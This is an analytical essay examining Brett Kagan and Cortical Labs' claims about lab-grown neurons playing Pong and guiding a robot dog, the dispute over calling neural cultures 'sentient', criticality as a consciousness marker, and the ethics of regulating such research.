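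Smithsonian magazine, citing New Scientist, reported mixed reactions from outside scientists. Andrew Adamatzky, a computer scientist at the University of the West of England, saw "real advances" in controlling and training living neural systems. Steve Furber of the University of Manchester said scientists do not fully understand how the neurons play or how they could know what is expected of them.

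Kagan was more careful in the May podcast than in the video. He said the project "wasn't a rigorous scientific experiment" and was meant to find out what newcomers could do with the company's tools. The project is good evidence of what they could do, since the original Pong system took about 18 months to build.

### The robot dog

Kagan's 2023 talk included a computer-generated robot dog. He said robots already walked well but needed help finding their way around new places, which neurons might provide. In October 2026 Cortical Labs showed a real robot dog. Cultured human neurons steered it to a target, according to WATTBA's *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026). McRae's *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (2026) covers the robot alongside the company's grid project with Honda.

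Adrien (2026) writes in *Un chien robot guidé par des neurones humains vivants* that the cells help choose the robot's movements. That is more accurate than the headline of Nield's article, which calls the robot "powered by human brain cells". WATTBA mentions a higher score than an AI program's, but that score came from a virtual test, not from the robot.

Reaching a target is also much easier than what a guide dog does. If the robot receives the same kind of directional signal as the simulated agent did, it could reach the target by following a one-line rule to turn towards the strongest signal. To support Kagan's idea, the cells would have to do better than that rule in places where it fails, such as an unfamiliar, cluttered room.

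### His replies to charges of hype

When people point out how limited the systems are, Kagan usually agrees and says that the technology is young. In 2023 he compared it to the first transistors, which were ugly and ungainly but "could do some useful stuff". Crude devices sometimes improve enormously, as transistors did, but many never do. Early transistors could also amplify signals, which people were already paying for vacuum tubes to do, while neurons on chips do not yet have a comparable job in computing.

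Kagan answers charges of hype about the Pong experiment by comparing the cell culture to a bumblebee, though he conceded that a single layer of cells makes only a "flat bumblebee". The comparison is based on the number of cells, which he himself says is a poor guide to ability. Real bumblebees are also more capable. In 2017, researchers at Queen Mary University of London reported training them to roll a ball to a target for sugar water.

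Kagan told StarTalk that he and his colleagues like to think of themselves as "anti-hype scientists". He also said in the interview that with enough money and time they could recreate the complexity of a bee's brain, and that bee-level intelligence would outperform any drone run by machine learning. The Pong and grid results fall far short of supporting either prediction.

Kagan's most modest description of the technology is "a new tool in the intelligence toolbox", to use alongside silicon. The company's marketing has gone much further. New Atlas quoted its claims that the neurons learn and adapt "as we do" and show "more intuition, insight and creativity" than conventional systems. Kagan told Widdicombe and colleagues that the cultures were not creative in the human sense. Cognitive Wonderland adds that the promotional videos of Pong show long rallies, which were rare in the data. But Kagan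 has made big claims too. University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing* quotes him as saying, "we're building a new kind of intelligence."

His strongest reply is that the cultures could be useful for testing drugs long before they are useful as computers. He says that between 93% and 99% of clinical trials for neuropsychiatric drugs fail, partly because researchers test drugs on neurons that aren't performing a task. He argues that because a neuron's function is to process information, researchers should measure how a drug changes a culture's performance on a task. If only 1% of new drugs succeed, raising that to 2% through better screening would double the number of new treatments.

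In 2023 he described an early test on cultures made almost entirely of excitatory neurons, which fire too much and serve as a rough model of epilepsy. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, calmed the activity and restored some learning in Pong, and the effect depended on the dose. He called the evidence "very preliminary". It suggests that the method can detect a drug already known to work, but not yet that it can predict which new drugs will help patients. For this use, a drug only has to change the cells' performance by enough to measure, even if they play badly or lose to an algorithm.

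## Whether neural cultures could be conscious or deserve moral concern

Kagan and colleagues wrote in the title of their 2022 Pong paper that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". Most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel. The team used a narrower definition from earlier work by Friston and others, "responsive to sensory impressions", and added that the response must come through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, a culture is sentient if it adapts to signals from outside, whether or not it feels anything.

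Objections came within days. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for the sceptics' society The NESS (2022), called the title "far more misleading" than the claim that the cells played Pong. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist who liked the work, told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the dishes were "not SciFi style intelligence" but simple circuit responses.

In March 2023 thirty researchers published a formal objection in *Neuron*, titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" and defended it as legitimate. They disputed the original paper's key claim, that a single layer of cortical cells can display "intelligent and sentient behavior", and objected to the word "intelligent" as well as "sentient".

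In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, a reply the journal printed alongside, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had meant the word to be "deflationary and principled". Researchers who use the free energy principle give technical meanings to many everyday words. A "belief", for example, is a probability distribution. Kagan and colleagues also cited a survey that had found at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and said that their usage agreed with many of them. They denied overselling the work, but accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies that Balci and colleagues had identified.

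The reply makes clear that Kagan and his co-authors were not claiming that the cells had feelings, and the Pong results are reasonable evidence that the cultures meet the narrow definition. It doesn't settle whether they should have used "sentience" in a title, where readers can't see the definition. Kagan knew that readers might confuse it with consciousness. About seven months before the Pong paper came out, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022), in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, criticised a group of ethicists for using "sentient" and "conscious" interchangeably, while conceding that people do so in everyday speech. The 71 definitions do little to justify the word either, because with so many, almost any adaptive system will satisfy at least one.

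The reply also cites an analysis in which under 9% of responses to the paper were negative. That figure measures whether people liked the news, not whether they understood it, and someone who wrongly thought scientists had made neurons that feel might have been delighted. The denial of overselling fits the journal article better than the company's publicity. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) quotes a 2021 post in which Cortical Labs called its creation "an entirely new mode of being".

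### The call for shared terms

Kagan and his co-authors proposed that journals print glossaries and that the field eventually agree on standard definitions. In 2023 he told New Atlas that discussing the technology was "almost impossible, because nobody can agree on what these words mean".

Kagan's team used to call its feedback to the cells "reward" and "punishment", in the behaviourist's sense of anything that makes a behaviour more or less likely. In the May 2026 podcast *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neurons in a dish to play video games*, he said that many people had misunderstood this, so he now calls the feedback "reinforcing" or "plasticity-inducing", which means that it encourages the cells to change their pattern of firing. Neither term suggests pleasure or pain.

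But he also defended saying that cells "perceive", arguing that the most basic form of a thing is still the thing. That may be right for perception, if perceiving only means processing signals. The argument is a poor defence of "sentience", because Kagan and his co-authors distinguished responding from feeling in a 2022 commentary. Their example was blindsight, a condition in which people act on visual information while reporting no experience of seeing. If responding can occur without experience, responsiveness is not simply a small amount of feeling, and using one word for both hides the distinction he wants readers to notice.

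Researchers have not reached a consensus. In *The End of Personification* (2024), van Till and Bunnik warned against committing the "mereological fallacy" when describing lab-grown neural tissue, which means crediting a part with what only the whole can do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), avoids the word "sentience" because he considers it "more prone to confusion", and cites Kagan's papers as examples of the term's narrow use.

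### Criticality as a marker of consciousness

Kagan says there is no evidence that today's neural cultures experience anything. His most detailed argument concerns criticality, a state of network activity at the boundary between order and disorder. Some researchers had proposed criticality as a sign of consciousness, partly because people's brain activity moves away from it when they lose consciousness.

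Neural activity spreads in cascades called avalanches. The branching ratio is the average number of neurons active at the next moment for each neuron active now. Avalanches die out quickly when the ratio is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. A critical network has a ratio of 1.

A second measure, the deviation from criticality, uses the avalanches' sizes and durations. In a critical network, the frequency of avalanches of size *S* is proportional to *S*^−τ, and the frequency of those of duration *D* is proportional to *D*^−α. The average size of an avalanche lasting *D* should then grow as *D*^β, where β = (α − 1)/(τ − 1). The deviation is the gap between this predicted β and the one that best fits the recording, so it is zero at criticality.

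Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues applied these measures to DishBrain cultures in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (2023). In 308 sessions from 14 cultures, activity was closer to critical during Pong than at rest. The researchers then used 41 cultures to compare the three kinds of feedback from the Pong study.

| Condition | Sessions | Branching ratio | Deviation from criticality | Hits per miss |
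|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, no stimulation | 209 | 0.914 | 2.01 | 0.75 |
| Play, usual feedback | 113 | 0.956 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Play, silence after a miss | 119 | 0.970 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Play, no feedback | 95 | 0.960 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The cultures in the last row received signals about the ball but faced no consequences for missing it. They did not play better than resting cultures by a statistically significant margin, but their activity was far closer to critical. Kagan told New Atlas that criticality is therefore "simply what happens to a complex system in a structured information environment".

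The study supports most of that sentence, but not the word "structured". The resting cultures received no stimulation, so any stimulation might have had the same effect. To find out, the team would have to give some cultures the same number of pulses in a meaningless order.

In the May podcast, Kagan also said the work had demonstrated that criticality is necessary but not sufficient. The study did show that it isn't sufficient for learning. To show that it is necessary, the team would have had to push cultures away from criticality and find that they stopped learning, which they did not do. Across sessions, each criticality measure accounted for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in performance.

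### What follows if the marker fails

None of this shows that the cultures lack consciousness. The study did not measure consciousness, and the argument that criticality is not enough for consciousness depends on the assumption that the cultures are not conscious. Someone who believes criticality is enough could conclude from the same table that the cultures become conscious when they play Pong.

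Probability makes the point clearer. The odds that a system is conscious, once a marker has appeared, are the earlier odds multiplied by

*p*(marker | conscious) / *p*(marker | not conscious).

If criticality is just as common in systems without consciousness as in systems with it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding it in the cultures doesn't change the odds that they are conscious. Discrediting criticality as a marker therefore removes a reason to think the cultures are conscious, but it isn't evidence that they aren't.

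The low starting odds need another basis, and the best one is the cultures' structure. In 2022, Kagan and his co-authors compared the Pong cultures to Hydrozoa, a group of simple animals related to jellyfish, which few people consider conscious. Milford and colleagues, who are much more worried than he is, note that many theories of consciousness give a special role to circuits linking the cortex with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and that the cerebellum seems to matter much less despite its huge number of neurons. A flat layer of cortical cells has no thalamus and little organisation of any kind, which is a good reason to doubt that it feels anything, though the strength of that reason depends on how sound those theories are.

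Kagan's newest proposal is a mathematical test for agency, which his team had under review in May 2026. To pass, a system must be third-order in the sense he gave in the podcast, meaning that its past changes shape later ones. A thermostat fails, so it is not an agent. Passing does not prove that a system is an agent, because agency may require much more. Kagan hopes to develop similar tests that would rule out consciousness in some systems. But a culture that really learns should pass a test of this kind, so these tests would be least likely to rule out consciousness in the cultures that interest him most.

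### His moral position

In the New Atlas interview, Kagan called it "very unlikely" that his systems would develop consciousness. If they did, he would want researchers to agree on definitions first, then find markers of consciousness that work, and only then ask whether experiments on a system with those markers were right. He is "very against" slippery-slope arguments, which object to today's cultures because of what later ones could become. His objection is fair against a ban on cultures that play Pong, but weaker against people who want rules for later systems, since the company intends to build more capable ones.

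Kagan does not think awareness in neural cultures would automatically rule out experiments. He pointed out that people experiment on animals and eat them, and he believes animals have some level of consciousness. In his view, testing on tissue with a little awareness could be worthwhile if it led to a cure for dementia, for example.

This argument from consistency works against anyone who accepts research on mice but would forbid it on a culture less aware than a mouse, though not against someone who thinks the research on mice is wrong. Animal research also comes with conditions. Committees weigh the harm against the benefit, and researchers watch for distress and can give painkillers. Nobody knows what distress would look like in a culture, or how to relieve it.

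A dementia cure is also an especially favourable example. Curing a disease might justify some risk of causing suffering, but it is hard to see how playing *Doom* could, and the company's best-known demonstrations are video games. Kagan mentioned in the same interview that people also ask whether the neurons can mine Bitcoin.

Kagan rejects the idea that cells deserve extra protection just because they are human. In the 2022 commentary, he and his co-authors argued that people should judge engineered tissue by comparing it with animals of similar complexity. They considered even the most complex organoids (small three-dimensional clumps of neural tissue) comparable to arthropods, such as insects and crabs, and noted that most countries give arthropods little or no protection. If moral status depends on experience, he is right that the species of the cell should not matter by itself. But the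 law is a poor guide to whether arthropods feel. Britain recognised crabs and lobsters as sentient in an act passed about a month after the commentary appeared.

### Governing the research

Kagan's approach to oversight is anticipatory governance, which means identifying a technology's likely benefits and problems early enough to influence both. The benefits he lists include fewer animal experiments, drug tests on a patient's own cells, lower power use and a better understanding of consciousness. He told New Atlas that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough".

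That goes too far. Ethics committees approved the Pong experiments under Australian rules on human research and animal use, although those rules protect cell donors and animals, not the cultures. Governments also regulate things they don't fully understand. Britain, for example, limited embryo research to the first 14 days of development while people still disagreed deeply about the moral status of embryos.

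Kagan is proud of having won over critics. He said that some of his co-authors on a 2023 ethics paper had earlier written one "basically calling for prohibition", and that he had written in to point out errors. He did not name them, but the description fits Tsutomu Sawai, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and whose group the 2022 commentary criticized. If Kagan meant Sawai, the change of mind may have been smaller than he suggests, because in 2022 he and his co-authors described Sawai's group as proposing regulation and precaution, which fall short of prohibition.

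They objected to precaution mainly because nobody had clear evidence of consciousness in organoids, while restrictions would delay medical research and prolong experiments on animals. The harm to animals is real. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason, because the same commentary calls for better techniques to detect consciousness, and failing to find something with an unreliable test is only weak evidence that it is absent. Yet the commentary ends by describing organoids as a model "that does not experience suffering", which is a much stronger claim than saying there is no evidence that they do.

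### The artificial-suffering objection

Milford and colleagues base their argument on the team's own theory, the free energy principle. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, and Friston have extended the principle into a theory of consciousness in which rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. If a more complex version of DishBrain were conscious in this way, the noise after every miss would feel unpleasant.

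They then apply four conditions for suffering from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The system must be conscious. It must have a model of itself, so that the experience is its own. It must have preferences that events can frustrate, leaving it in a negative state. And it must be unable to recognize that state as merely a representation. Milford and colleagues doubt that a million neurons are enough for the first condition, and they call the second an open question. They think prediction errors could meet the third, and they see no reason to expect that human neurons would fail to meet the fourth.

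They conclude that DishBrain provides no clear evidence of suffering but is compatible with Metzinger's conditions. They do not call for a moratorium, but they want research like this "strictly curtailed" until researchers agree on how to measure consciousness and how much suffering to accept, with limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses and the duration.

The weakest step in the argument is from the free energy principle to feeling. Friston intends the principle to cover self-organising systems in general, including single cells, so accepting it does not imply that surprise feels bad. That claim comes from Solms's further theory, which traces feeling to the upper brainstem and to bodily needs such as food and warmth. The theory fits the Pong cultures badly because they were cortical cells with no brainstem or body. The argument for a self-model is also weak. Milford and colleagues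 infer a possible rudimentary one from the culture's ability to adapt, which plenty of simple software also has.

Kagan is also less committed to the theory than "the creators' own assumptions" implies. In the May podcast he said he differs slightly from Friston, whose side treats free energy as the principal driver of such systems. Kagan thinks it is one of several drivers and is working on another, related to complexity. If the noise works by disrupting connections, as the Pong paper also suggested, the cells could learn without anything resembling avoidance.

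A weaker form of the objection still holds. If cultures ever become able to feel, random stimulation would be an obvious concern, and the company still used it in the 2026 grid study. Testing gentler signals now would take little effort compared with redesigning the training later.

Kagan made his case against precaution in 2022, before this argument appeared. His fullest later discussion of the ethics is a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, which does not cite Milford and colleagues or discuss whether the training signal could cause suffering.

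### His view since 2025

In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues argue that the worry about consciousness is a reason to do the research. In a person, neural activity linked to consciousness is mixed with activity from attention, memory and reporting an experience, while a neural culture has far fewer processes to separate. They propose testing each suggested marker of consciousness on increasingly complex systems, from cultures to animals to people.

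A marker that appears in a flat layer of cells is probably detecting something more basic than consciousness. If a marker appears only after researchers add a certain structure or kind of input, that addition may be part of what consciousness requires. They call this approach "experimental neuroethics". Their example is criticality, which they now call "unsuitable as a standalone marker" while accepting that it is useful in clinics. A marker can work well in people, whose brains are broadly alike, but fail in a cell culture. Their position on criticality is more careful than what Kagan told New Atlas, and the data support it.

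In the University of Melbourne's *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?*, co-author Lomax Boyd says the method also "helps identify when biological systems may develop morally relevant states". The method is better suited to discarding markers of consciousness, because that only requires researchers to agree that the simplest cultures are not conscious, and most do. That agreement will weaken as cultures become more complex. If a marker then appears in a culture, the marker could be bad or the culture could be conscious.

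In 2026 Kagan said that the system is not "even as complex as an insect". That is surely true of a flat culture, whatever its cell count. But it is morally reassuring only if insects do not matter morally, and in 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which states that conscious experience in insects is a realistic possibility.

The comparison may not hold for long, either. Kagan said in May that the company also works with organoids, which he had placed level with arthropods in 2022. He has also talked of recreating the complexity of a bee's brain. His tiered response would matter most then, but neither the New Atlas interview nor the 2025 paper gives a size, structure or test result at which stricter rules would begin. Milford and colleagues ask for limits on the number of neurons but don't give a figure.
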